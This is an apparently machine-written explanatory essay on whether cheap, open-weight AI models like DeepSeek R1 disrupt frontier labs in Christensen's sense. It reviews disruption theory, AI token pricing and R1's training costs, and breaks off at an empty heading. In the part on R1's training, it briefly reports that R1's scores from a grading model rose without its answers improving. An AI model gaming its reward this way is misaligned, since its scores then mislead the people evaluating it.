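# Cheap, open-weight and specialized AI models as a claimed low-end disruption of frontier systems

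## What low-end disruption means and what is claimed about cheap AI models

Many business and technology writers claim that cheap AI models are good enough for most work and will therefore displace expensive frontier models, starting at the low end of the market. Frontier models are the most capable general AI models available at a given date, and they come mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The claim became common in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the price.

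Fortune's *DeepSeek shows AI startups can now outpace the tech giants* (2025) asks why anyone would pay for the expensive product if the cheap one works as well. The implication for investors, according to the BCG Henderson Institute, a consulting firm's think tank, is that the leading laboratories can keep pushing the frontier at great cost but can no longer count on private customers to pay for it. Others applied the theory of disruptive innovation, which Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School introduced in 1995. The business school IMD (2025) compared DeepSeek to Christensen's classic cases of disk drives and steel mills. Silberzahn (2025), in *Disruptive innovation*, likened the established AI companies to traditional airlines, which understood low-cost carriers but had a business model and assets that made copying them unattractive.

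### How low-end disruption works

In a low-end disruption, an entrant with a worse but cheaper product wins the least demanding customers, improves, and then displaces established firms in the rest of the market. Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015), in *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*, complain that people use "disruption" for any upheaval in which successful companies stumble. Their definition is much narrower and describes a process, not a product at one moment.

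Low-end disruption begins with a successful incumbent (an established supplier). Its most demanding customers are usually its most profitable, so it keeps improving the product in the ways they already value. Christensen calls this sustaining innovation, and it includes large breakthroughs as well as small refinements. Performance then tends to rise faster than customers' ability to use it. At some point the product offers more than the less demanding customers need, which is called overshoot, and they stop paying extra for further improvement.

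Overshoot gives the entrant a foothold. The entrant's product is worse by the usual measures, but it costs less and is good enough for customers at the bottom of the market. The incumbent could fight to keep these customers but seldom does, because they bring thin margins and the same money and staff earn more one tier up. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018), in *Disruptive Innovation*, trace this to how companies allocate resources. In the disk-drive industry, projects with high margins and identifiable customers got the funding even where senior managers explicitly wanted to pursue the new, smaller markets.

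The incumbent's retreat also pushes the entrant upmarket. While the incumbent still sells at the bottom, several cheap rivals can profit by undercutting its high prices. Once it leaves, they can only undercut each other, so to restore their profits they have to improve the product and compete in the next tier. To do this, the entrant needs a technology it can improve without taking on the incumbent's costs. In Harvard Magazine's *Clayton Christensen on disruptive innovation* (2014), Christensen gives the budget hotel chain as a counterexample, because it could move upmarket only by copying a luxury chain's business model. Mainstream customers switch last, since they rarely switch for price alone and wait until the cheaper product meets their standards.

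Steel is the standard example of low-end disruption. Minimills melt scrap in electric furnaces, whereas integrated steelworks extract iron from ore in blast furnaces. In the 1960s the minimills' steel was fit only for rebar, the bars inside concrete, and the integrated producers were glad to give up that low-margin business. The minimills then moved into structural beams and, by the 1990s and 2000s, sheet steel (Ojomo 2025, *Why AI is different and what disruptive innovation theory predicts*). The minimill company Nucor needed more than 40 years to match the revenue of the largest integrated steelmaker. Minimills "displaced" the integrated producers in the sense of taking a large share of their market, but the older technology survived. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, in *Reallocation and Technology*, studied American plants from 1963 to 2002 and found that competition from minimills also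 revived productivity among the integrated producers, with output shifting to the more efficient of them.

The number of other industries that have followed the whole sequence is disputed. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports a survey of experts on 77 of the theory's own cases.

A product is also disruptive only relative to some competitor. Horn (2024) makes this point about generative AI as a whole in *What does Disruptive Innovation Theory have to say about AI?*, arguing that the technology is neither disruptive nor sustaining in itself and that this depends on the business model around it. Ojomo, for instance, describes ChatGPT and Gemini as newcomers that start with minor office tasks and move up into the core of other industries. In the argument about cheap models, however, their makers are the incumbents. Both accounts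 could be true, since they compare the same products with different rivals.

### Price competition and imitation

A low price alone does not make an entrant disruptive. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Foundations for Growth* illustrates this with figures from retailing. Full-service department stores earned a gross margin of about 40% and sold through their stock three times a year, for a yearly return of 120% on the money invested in stock. Discount stores earned only about 23% but sold through their stock more than five times a year, so their return was also close to 120%. If a department store had matched the discounters' prices, its margin of 23% on three turns a year would have returned only about 70%. It could earn 150% by giving the shelf space to cosmetics and fashion instead, at margins above 50%. Department stores therefore withdrew, and the discounters followed them upmarket. An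 entrant that cuts prices without such a difference in its costs accepts lower profits and gives incumbents no comparable reason to leave.

Falling prices for AI are therefore weak evidence of disruption by themselves. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that the effective price firms pay for tokens, the units of text in which suppliers meter AI use, fell 41% between March and September 2026. Either an ordinary price war or a disruption would produce that drop. Selland (2026), in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, examined about six weeks of data from OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to some 400 models. Most of the traffic went to cheap models, but the shift toward them came from the middle of the price range. Volume in the most expensive tier stayed roughly flat while the market grew by two thirds. Selland thought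 this looked more like ordinary price competition, but left the question of overshoot open because the data show which models buyers chose, not how much capability their work required.

Fast imitation can also look like disruption. An imitator copies what a leader has already shown to be possible and offers it to the leader's own customers. The Christian Science Monitor's *China’s DeepSeek impresses. But is a ‘fast follow’ good enough in AI?* raised the possibility that R1 was such an imitation within days of its release. Christensen and colleagues would class this kind of entry as sustaining, and they expect incumbents to fight it. In Christensen's study of disk drives, only 6% of the entrants that used this strategy succeeded.

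The Chinese models of 2026 fit the second description rather well. *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026), a Vox article, describes three that appeared within about two months, all nearly as capable as the American frontier models and far cheaper. A nearly equal product at a much lower price may take many customers, but it is not the visibly inferior product that an incumbent can ignore, and OpenAI and Anthropic have good reason to respond to it.

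### How companies build, price and combine AI models

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine what text it produces in reply to the text it receives. Training adjusts these numbers over months, using enormous amounts of text, until the model predicts text well. The trained values are called the model's weights. Anyone with the weights file and enough hardware can run the model without its maker's involvement.

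According to the Vox article, the first round of training a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Experts then grade the model's answers, and the model learns by trial and error on millions of problems. Fine-tuning is additional training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A hospital or bank can fine-tune a finished model on its own material, which is one common way to make a specialized model.

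Distillation means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company that distils gets much of the stronger model's ability without paying for the research that produced it. Entrants can distil incumbents' models, and incumbents can distil their own best models to sell a cheaper version.

Customers who use a model over the internet usually pay by the token, which is about three quarters of an English word. Suppliers set one price for input, the text the customer sends, and a higher one for output, the text the model writes. Tunguz (2026), in *There's not enough AI*, reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, and $0.20 and $1.20 for a cheaper related model, Luna. A request with 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would therefore cost 4.5 cents on Sol and 0.18 cents on Luna.

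That comparison assumes that both models write the same amount, which is often untrue. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens too. If Luna needed 37,000 output tokens where Sol needed 1,000, the two requests would cost the same. Differences in token use also affect measured price trends. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used posted prices for 3,208 models and found that the quality-adjusted price per token roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling, however, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked the cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks and found a far steeper decline, about 13-fold a year since 2023. A claim that a model is cheap therefore needs to specify whether it means per token, per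 task, or for a given level of performance.

The share of traffic that goes to cheap models depends on whether "cheap" refers to input or output prices. In Selland's data, about 80% of the traffic went to models that charged under $1 per million input tokens, but only 57% went to models that charged under $1 per million output tokens.

Buyers can use several models through routing, which sends each request to a model chosen for the request's difficulty and the model's price. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, gives two examples from October 2026: a Google agent that chooses between Gemini and Anthropic's Claude for each job, and a small Microsoft model built to direct requests to other models. Routing allows partial displacement, in which cheap models take the easy requests and frontier models keep the hard ones. Which models lead then depends on whether one measures tokens or spending. If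 a company sends 80% of its tokens to Luna and 20% to Sol, with the same mix of input and output, Luna has 80% of the tokens (its volume share) but only about 14% of the spending (its spend share).

### Cheap, small, open-weight and specialized

Writers who expect low-end disruption often use four descriptions of the entrant interchangeably. *Cheap* refers to the price the customer pays. *Small* refers to the number of parameters. A small language model can run on ordinary consumer hardware, which in 2025 usually meant fewer than about 10 billion parameters. *Open-weight* means that anyone can download the weights and run the model. *Specialized* means that the developer trained or adapted the model for one field or one kind of task. A model can fit all four descriptions, but two well-known models show how easily it can fit some and not others.

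| Property | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-5-Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Yes | Yes |
| Small | No (671 billion parameters) | Size not public |
| Open-weight | Yes | No |
| Specialized | No | No |

R1 was cheap to run despite its size partly because it uses only about 37 billion of its parameters per token. GPT-5-Nano, released in August 2025, is a low-priced model from an incumbent, OpenAI, which alone decides who may use it and at what price. A company that moves from a frontier model to R1 may want a lower bill or a model it can run on its own machines. R1 is neither small nor specialized, so the move is not evidence that the company prefers small or specialized models.

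Open-weight models are not necessarily cheap either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open-weight model at 60% of the closed leader's price, a discount but hardly a different class of product. Mozilla also distinguishes open weights from open source in the strict sense. It examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Open-weight models can also be enormous, such as Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026 and which has 816 billion parameters.

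### Two conclusions from one claim

Some writers conclude from this that the frontier companies will lose. The Vox article argues that investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion each partly because the cost of building a frontier model seemed to keep competitors out, and that cheap Chinese models suggest it does not. Evidence for this forecast would have to come from shares of spending, profit margins and how incumbents behave. Losing profits is also different from losing customers. Patience argues that open-weight models can cap frontier companies' prices without ever winning much of the market.

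The other conclusion is that AI will take the form of many specialized services instead of a few general agents. The engineer Eric Drexler described this prospect well before DeepSeek. He defines an AI service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task with bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a program that receives a contract, returns a translation and stops is an AI service. A general agent, by contrast, is one system that plans and acts across many kinds of task in pursuit of a goal.

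The forecast that incumbents will lose revenue is easily confused with the forecast that AI will become narrower. The Christensen Institute's *Are frontier AI models overshooting the Job to Be Done?* (2026), for example, describes the entrant's foothold as an offering that is simpler, narrower or cheaper. A cheaper offering threatens the incumbents' revenue, but only a narrower one would change the form of AI. DeepSeek could take most of OpenAI's customers with a general model, and AI would remain as general as before. OpenAI could also keep all its customers while serving them through thousands of narrow products. The forecast about form therefore needs evidence of what range of tasks each system handles and how far it acts without a fixed end point. Counting specialized products would not be enough, since a translation service and a contract-review service may both use the same general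 model.

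## Tests of disruption theory and how to apply them to AI

Christensen built the theory mainly on the disk-drive industry of the 1970s and 1980s, then applied it to dozens of others. A forecast that cheap AI models will follow the disk-drive pattern depends on how regularly those other industries followed it. The management scholars Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked industry experts about this in a survey published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2015.

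### A survey of Christensen's own cases

Christensen had dismissed earlier statistical tests as too blunt and argued that case histories would support the theory. King and Baatartogtokh therefore surveyed 79 experts on the 77 examples in Christensen's first two books, *The Innovator's Dilemma* and *The Innovator's Solution*. The experts remained anonymous and learned only at the end of the interview that the subject was disruption. King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, gives the number of experts as 82 and reports that 58% were academics. The others had written book-length industry histories, analyzed the companies for investors or worked in the industries.

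The questions covered four elements of the theory. According to the experts, incumbents were improving their products before the entrant arrived in 53 of the 77 cases, and the improvement overshot customers' needs in 17. In 47 cases, incumbents could have responded but failed to, although the questions behind this count covered only ability and legal barriers, not what the companies tried. Incumbents floundered in 48 cases, which the interviewers explained as losing significant market share. Only 7 cases, or 9%, had all four elements. The clearest matches included Amazon, Salesforce and the accounting program QuickBooks.

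The exceptions vary widely. When the meatpackers Swift and Armour began shipping beef by refrigerated railcar in the 1880s, local butchers were not improving and still used decades-old tools and methods. Computer animation replaced hand animation because drawing by hand cost too much, not because hand-drawn work was better than audiences needed. A physician could not see how surgery might overshoot and asked whether it would mean "too little risk of death". Postal services lacked the skills to compete with AOL in email, as well as the freedom to set prices and change labor arrangements. Credit scoring, another of the 77 cases, helped established lenders instead of displacing them.

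King and Baatartogtokh also found other explanations for incumbents' troubles. In at least 40% of the cases, changing conditions made large scale more valuable, so the market had room for fewer companies, old or new. In at least 30%, so many entrants rushed into a new opportunity that some were likely to find a better business model than the few incumbents did. Other incumbents were already weak because of old commitments. Bethlehem Steel, for example, had to support more and more retirees with fewer and fewer employees. This complicates even the standard example of steel, since the minimills were attacking companies that pension and health care costs had already damaged.

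### What the 9% can and cannot show

Christensen and Raynor picked these cases to illustrate the theory, so the cases should fit it unusually well. King and Baatartogtokh also gave the theory the benefit of the doubt when experts on the same case disagreed. Even so, only 9% of the cases matched the full sequence, which is strong evidence against treating it as a general law of business. King and Baatartogtokh would keep the theory as a warning to managers, not as a prediction of what most companies will do.

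The 9% cannot, however, be used as the probability that a new case will turn out to be a disruption, because the 77 cases are not a random sample of new technologies or of companies under attack. The individual judgments are also fragile because, with 79 experts for 77 cases, one person usually decided whether a case had a given element. King and Baatartogtokh correctly reply that several random errors would not change the main findings, but an error shared by most of the experts could.

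The overshoot question may have caused such an error. It asked whether products were improving faster than *most* customers could absorb, but a low-end entrant needs only some oversupplied customers at the bottom of the market. Christensen and colleagues also recognize new-market disruption, in which the entrant sells to people who previously bought nothing and does not need overshoot at all. The first personal photocopiers, for example, went to small organizations that could not afford a Xerox machine. The wording matters because overshoot limited the final count more than any other element, and requiring it meant that no more than 17 cases could pass.

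The figure also does not measure the danger to incumbents, which floundered in 48 of the cases (62%). The full pattern was absent in 41 of those 48. Frontier AI companies could likewise lose much of their business in a way that does not fit Christensen's theory.

### Replies to the survey

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, proposed a different count in *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*, a post on the blog Digitopoly written the week after the survey appeared. He would discard the 24 cases in which incumbents were not improving, because the theory is only about well-managed companies. He would also ignore overshoot, because a company can serve its current customers well and still miss a threat, and because it is hard to tell when customers have more than they need. He wanted to replace "floundering" with a stricter definition of failure, a blow from which the company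 does not recover.

Gans did not carry out this recount, but the survey's totals limit the possible results. At most 24 of the 48 floundering incumbents can be among the discarded cases, so between 24 and 48 of the remaining 53 cases (45% to 91%) would pass. A stricter definition of failure could lower that number.

Baatartogtokh replied below the post that overshoot is essential because it explains why incumbents neglect part of the market, which lets the entrant in. This seems right for low-end disruption, particularly for the argument about AI, whose premise is that cheap models are good enough. Baatartogtokh also thought Gans's definition of failure too strict, because a diversified company can lose one market and survive in others. This objection would apply to Google, which sells much more than AI models.

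Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman responded to the survey in *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, published in the same journal. Vázquez Sampere, of IE Business School, objected that 79 experts were too few for 77 industries and that the theory has more than four elements. The first objection is reasonable, but the second does not help the theory, because adding requirements can only reduce the number of cases that meet all of them. He also rejected the claim that scholars had seldom tested the theory, counting more than 40 articles that tested it. King had contributed to that literature. *Deflating Disruption Theory*, from the Tuck School of Business, mentions two earlier articles he wrote with Chris Tucci that also found the theory's predictive power limited.

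In *Keep Calm and Manage Disruption* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2017), Gans argues that the threat to many surviving incumbents may have been real, but their managers dealt with it. Microsoft built its own browser when Netscape's became popular. The disk-drive maker Seagate bought Conner Peripherals, a rival that was selling the next size of drive. Mergenthaler, a maker of typesetting machines, outlasted three changes of technology because it owned the fonts that newspapers wanted. Gans's explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because an incumbent's survival can be credited to good management while its failure still counts as confirmation. A useful test must therefore examine what incumbents did and how soon they did it.

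### Tests on other data

In *Demystifying Disruption*, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis (2011) avoided handpicking examples by studying all 36 technologies that companies had brought to market in seven fields, including lighting, printers and computer memory. They report that technologies that started out worse than the leading one came from incumbents as often as from entrants and rarely disrupted firms.

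In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), the economist Mitsuru Igami found support for one part of disruption theory in the disk drive industry, where the theory originated. He attributes at least 57% of the innovation gap between incumbents and entrants to cannibalization, a company's new product taking sales from its old one. The gap existed even though incumbents could innovate more cheaply.

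Christensen's later writing makes the theory narrower but also harder to test. He and his colleagues say Uber did not disrupt taxis, because it began with ordinary taxi customers and offered a service that many of them thought was better. They also say that a disruptive entrant can fail, and they call such failures "boundary markers" for the theory, not evidence against it.

### Six questions for the AI cases

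If an entrant's success or failure cannot show whether disruption occurred, a test has to examine the steps in between and specify beforehand which results would count against the theory. Horn began such a test for businesses that use AI, with four conditions: the business first serves people whom existing products overserve or do not reach, its product is worse by the usual measures, it can move upmarket without taking on costs like the incumbents', and incumbents have reason to ignore it. The questions below are similar but also cover the incumbents' own progress and losses, and they include a quantity to measure for each step.

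| Question | What to measure | Result that counts against disruption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the entrant start worse and cheaper? | Quality and price per completed task at launch, compared with the best incumbent model of that date | The quality is about equal, or the price is no lower |
| 2. Were incumbents still improving? | Results of successive frontier models on work that existing customers pay for | Incumbents had stalled before the entrant arrived |
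| 3. Were customers oversupplied? | Share of customers' work on which a better model adds nothing they would pay for | Customers pay more for each improvement, or would if they had the budget |
| 4. Could incumbents respond, and did they? | Time until incumbents offer a similar model at a similar price, and their profit on it | They respond quickly and profitably, or they had no means to respond |
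| 5. Did the entrant move upmarket and keep its cost advantage? | Entrant's share of demanding work, and its cost relative to incumbents' at equal quality | It stays with easy work, or its costs rise to the incumbents' level |
| 6. Did incumbents lose revenue and not only share? | Incumbents' revenue and profit margins in the market under attack | Revenue and margins hold up while share falls |

None of these questions asks whether the entrant's model is small, open-weight or specialized, so a large general model could pass all six.

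**1. Did the entrant start worse and cheaper?** An entrant must meet both conditions. Tesla fails this test because it entered at the expensive end of the car market, where established manufacturers had a strong incentive to compete. The combination is also less common than the theory implies. In the working paper behind their article, Sood and Tellis (2010) found that only 12% of the technologies that started out worse were also cheaper than the leading one. A low price at entry did raise the chance of disruption, which was the only part of the theory their data supported. The 12% figure does not transfer directly to AI, because Sood and Tellis counted technologies as different only if they used different scientific principles, as incandescent and LED lamps do. Cheap and expensive language models work in much the same way.

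For AI models, the comparison should use price per completed task rather than price per token, and data on quality should come from customers' own work where available. A cheap model that matches a frontier model on public tests but makes more mistakes in use is still the worse product.

**2. Were incumbents still improving?** If incumbents had stopped improving, a newcomer could overtake them without Christensen's mechanism, and their fall would be ordinary decline rather than disruption. The improvement has to be in something that existing customers value. If a frontier model gets much better at mathematics but no better at the medical summaries a hospital buys, the incumbent has stalled for that hospital.

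**3. Were customers oversupplied?** The survey of the 77 cases shows how hard this is to judge from outside, so the evidence should come from customers' behavior, such as their choices in blind comparisons on their own tasks. Purchases are also evidence, but they are easy to misread, since a company may use a cheap model only because it cannot afford the better one. A price cut on the better model helps to show whether this is so. If customers switch to it while it still costs more than their current model, they wanted the extra capability.

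The result also depends on the threshold for overshoot. Christensen and colleagues, in discussing taxis, require overshoot for "a material number of customers", a lower threshold than the majority in the survey's wording. Overshoot also has to be measured more than once, because customers' needs grow. In local computer networks, one of the 77 cases, customers kept finding uses for the additional capacity as data rates rose. An AI customer who has more capability than they need this year may have found harder work for it by next year.

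**4. Could incumbents respond, and did they?** In the disruptive pattern, an incumbent is able to respond but hesitates, typically to protect a more profitable product. An incumbent with no means to respond, like the postal services facing email, is a case of obsolescence, and one that responds at once lacks the conflicting incentives the theory depends on. In Igami (2013), an earlier version of the disk-drive study, only about half of the incumbents ever adopted the next generation of drives, and those that did were about two years behind the entrants. Since new AI models appear every few months, a delay of one or two model generations would be a fairer standard for AI than two years.

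Incumbents can also respond by partnering with an entrant or buying it. Gans and two colleagues studied more than 50 years of speech recognition start-ups, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. Entrants that began by competing with incumbents were four times more likely to switch to cooperation if their technology was disruptive. A test of disruption should therefore count licensing deals and acquisitions as responses, and consider when they happened. A quick response counts against disruption, while a late one, after the entrant has taken important customers, suggests that the disruption was real and the incumbent stopped it.

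**5. Did the entrant move upmarket and keep its cost advantage?** An entrant can improve and still fail to move upmarket, because the incumbents' product improves too. Christensen and Raynor predicted in 2003 that ultrasound would disrupt X-ray imaging. According to King and Baatartogtokh, better X-ray methods and magnetic resonance imaging instead confined ultrasound to specialized uses such as prenatal care. Cheap AI models could similarly stay confined to simple requests for years while frontier models take on each new kind of difficult work. Routing requests between models would make this division easier to maintain.

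Entrants can also lose their cost advantage as they move upmarket. Christensen and colleagues describe how new American colleges tried to rise by paying for research, dormitories and sports facilities, as the elite universities did. The colleges improved, but the ranking hardly changed. An AI entrant would repeat this if it needed as much computing power as the incumbents to match their best models. Investors or a parent company may cover its losses and keep its prices low for a time, so cost is a better measure than price wherever the figures are available.

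**6. Did incumbents lose revenue as well as market share?** In a fast-growing market, a company's revenue can rise while its share falls. A company with 80% of a $10 billion market earns $8 billion. If the market triples and the company's share drops to 50%, it earns $15 billion. Christensen and colleagues expect disruption to reduce incumbents' share first and their profitability later, so a falling share may or may not be an early stage of disruption. For a diversified company such as Google, the relevant figures are for AI models, not the whole business. Lower revenue is not sufficient evidence of disruption either, since an ordinary price war would also reduce it.

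Questions 5 and 6 may take years to answer. Compaq took 12 years to catch up with the minicomputer maker DEC, and that was a fast disruption. The AI cases go back only to 2023, so for some of them it will be too early to tell. A case can be ruled out sooner if the entrant was as good as the incumbents at launch, or if the incumbents matched its offer within months at a profit, because its later success would then need a different explanation.

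## DeepSeek R1 in January 2025

DeepSeek (2025) released R1 on January 20, 2025, and said it performed on par with o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time. It released the weights under the MIT License, which lets anyone run, modify and sell the model. DeepSeek also sold access to R1 for $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. According to VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*, OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much.

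Investors took a week to react. American technology shares fell sharply on Monday, January 27, by which time DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded in Apple's App Store. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost 17% of its value, or close to $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any American company (NBC DFW, *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap, biggest one-day loss*). Shares in the chip company Broadcom fell more than 19% (Nusca, 2025, *DeepSeek*). Shares in companies that build or sell AI models fell much less. During the day, Microsoft was down 3.8%, Google's parent Alphabet 3.3% and Meta 3.1% (Rogelberg, 2025, *Satya Nadella believes Chinese AI startup DeepSeek could be a win*). The comparison is rough, because those companies have many other businesses and OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares. Still, investors seem to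 have worried more about demand for chips than about customers leaving the frontier companies.

### Where the low cost came from

R1 is a further-trained version of V3, a general model that DeepSeek released in December 2024. Most of the savings came from V3's design and training, which DeepSeek describes in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

The largest saving came from a design called mixture of experts. An ordinary language model uses all its parameters for every token. Most layers of V3 instead contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a scoring step picks the eight that best suit each token. Another expert runs for every token. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token.

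Training a model takes roughly six calculations per active parameter for each token of training text. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. If all 671 billion of its parameters had been active, it would have taken 18 times as many. The programmer Simon Willison compared V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained on about as much text. Llama needed 11 times as many hours on GPUs, the processors that train AI models. It uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token, which is also about 11 times as many as V3 uses. The two ratios match partly by luck, since the companies trained their models differently, but the match suggests that mixture of experts explains most of the difference in GPU hours.

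This design can send too many tokens to some experts while others do almost nothing. DeepSeek corrected this after every training step by lowering the scores of overloaded experts and raising those of idle ones. The experts also sit on different GPUs, so data must constantly travel between them. DeepSeek trained on H800s, which Nvidia developed for China under American export rules and which exchange data more slowly than the standard H100. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, roughly estimates in *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* that this traffic alone could have taken longer than the whole 55-day run. DeepSeek avoided that by moving data while the GPUs were calculating and by favoring combinations of experts located close together. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the GPUs reached only 23% of their theoretical capacity.

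DeepSeek also saved on training by using low-precision arithmetic. Training usually stores each number in at least 16 bits, but DeepSeek used 8 bits for much of the work, which halves the memory those numbers need and lets a GPU do more calculations per second. Because rounding errors can build up, DeepSeek kept higher precision for some of the work. It reports that nobody had previously shown 8-bit training to work on such a large model.

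DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to teach the model to reason. The company's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure for an initial version called R1-Zero:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, each with its reasoning.
2. A program checks the final answers, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, apart from a separate reward for using the right format.
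3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25, the correct answers get about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6.
4. Training makes the answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, with a limit on how far the model can change at once.

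R1-Zero's training doesn't require people to write example solutions. It compares answers within a group, so it also doesn't need a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how good each answer is. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek trained R1 first on several thousand readable examples, then repeated the reinforcement learning, trained the model on about 800,000 further examples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. The method works best where a program can check the answer. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it could not easily verify them. For general requests such as writing, it had to use another model to score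 the answers, and found that R1's scores could rise without its answers getting better.

### What the $5.576 million covers

The widely cited training cost of $5.576 million is for V3, not R1. In its V3 report, DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying 2.788 million GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The initial training on text accounts for $5.328 million, training the model to handle longer texts for $0.238 million, and the remaining stages for $0.01 million. DeepSeek stated in the same report that the total excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries.

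DeepSeek first published a cost for R1's additional training in September 2025, when the journal Nature published a revised version of the R1 paper. It reported $294,000, for 147,000 GPU hours at the same rental price. Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million in January, assuming much larger batches of answers than DeepSeek used. Some headlines, including CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, presented DeepSeek's figure as the cost of the whole model. The $294,000 is in addition to V3's cost, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains, so the final training runs for R1 cost about $5.9 million in total.

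Estimates of the full cost of developing V3 range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. heise online's *DeepSeek*, drawing on the research firm SemiAnalysis, concludes that the $5.6 million was probably a small part of the total. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion. He could not confirm the reports, but writes that if they are right, DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American AI companies.

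Many commentators compared the $5.6 million with the roughly $100 million that OpenAI reportedly spent on GPT-4, which was almost two years old by then. A fairer comparison is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost Anthropic a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to Amodei. By that comparison, V3 would have been several times cheaper, not 20 times. Some accounts also understated DeepSeek's hardware. Silberzahn wrote that it had used game-console GPUs, but the V3 report lists 2,048 H800s, which are data-center chips. As Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* argues, the cost of a final training run is a poor measure of what it costs to stay at the frontier, because a company must also pay for the research that leads up to it.

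R1's price depends mostly on the cost of running the model and on DeepSeek's profit margin, so cheap training does not explain the low price either. Epoch AI attributes most of the price gap between R1 and o1 to OpenAI's large markup and DeepSeek's willingness to sell near cost, although R1 may also have been somewhat more efficient.

### R1 as a case of disruption

In *Why DeepSeek shouldn’t have been a surprise* (Harvard Business Review, 2025), Choudhury, Balasubramanian and Xu argue that disruption theory could have predicted a challenger like DeepSeek. They describe its model as smaller, more efficient and much cheaper than its American rivals, and as good enough for many users though not cutting-edge. They add that many Chinese language models specialize in a particular field rather than general tasks.

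R1 fits only part of this description, because it was much cheaper than OpenAI's o1 but neither small nor specialized. OpenAI has not published o1's size, so outsiders cannot tell which of the two is smaller. R1's reinforcement learning concentrated on mathematics, code, science and logic, but DeepSeek also included 66,000 general questions and tested the model on tasks ranging from factual knowledge to open-ended writing. The description better fits the six small models, of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek distilled from R1 and released alongside it. DeepSeek rated the largest two as equal to o1-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, but they were not what alarmed investors.

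In IMD's *How a 30-Year-Old Chart Explains Intel’s Fall, Nvidia’s Rise, and DeepSeek’s Disruption* (2025), Howard Yu, a former doctoral student of Christensen's, also sees a low-end disruption, but mainly of Nvidia. Intel kept improving its powerful, profitable processors while simpler ARM-based chips took over smartphones. Yu thinks Nvidia could repeat Intel's mistake, because DeepSeek achieved similar results with fewer and weaker chips. He also expects developers in poorer countries to accept a model that is "90% as good but 50% the cost".

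DeepSeek's position differs from ARM's, however, because it bought its chips from Nvidia and did not sell a rival product. If DeepSeek's methods spread, Nvidia might sell fewer chips, or more of its cheaper ones, but disruption would require another chipmaker to take Nvidia's customers. Yu also says that DeepSeek had no revenue targets and charged little more than it needed to recover its training costs. This helps explain the low price, but in Christensen's account the entrant moves upmarket because it needs higher profits, and DeepSeek would lack that motive.

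In Hardcore Software's *DeepSeek Has Been Inevitable and Here's Why (History Tells Us)*, former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky compares R1 to earlier shifts in computing. He argues that large companies "scale up" by spending more on bigger versions of what they have, until someone "scales out" with many smaller, cheaper machines, as happened to mainframes with the arrival of minicomputers and then personal computers. AT&T dismissed internet technology as a toy and planned to build an information network by expanding its telephone system, but the internet won. Sinofsky concludes that AI models are becoming commodities and that someone outside the leading American companies was bound to show it.

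Sinofsky mentions Christensen only in passing. His argument requires only that core technologies become cheap and widely available, not that customers have more capability than they need. R1 supports this quite well, since anyone could download a model close to o1. It is a weaker example of scaling out, because DeepSeek trained it on one tightly connected cluster. Even at one byte per parameter, its weights take up about 671 gigabytes, far too much for an ordinary computer.

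### Other explanations

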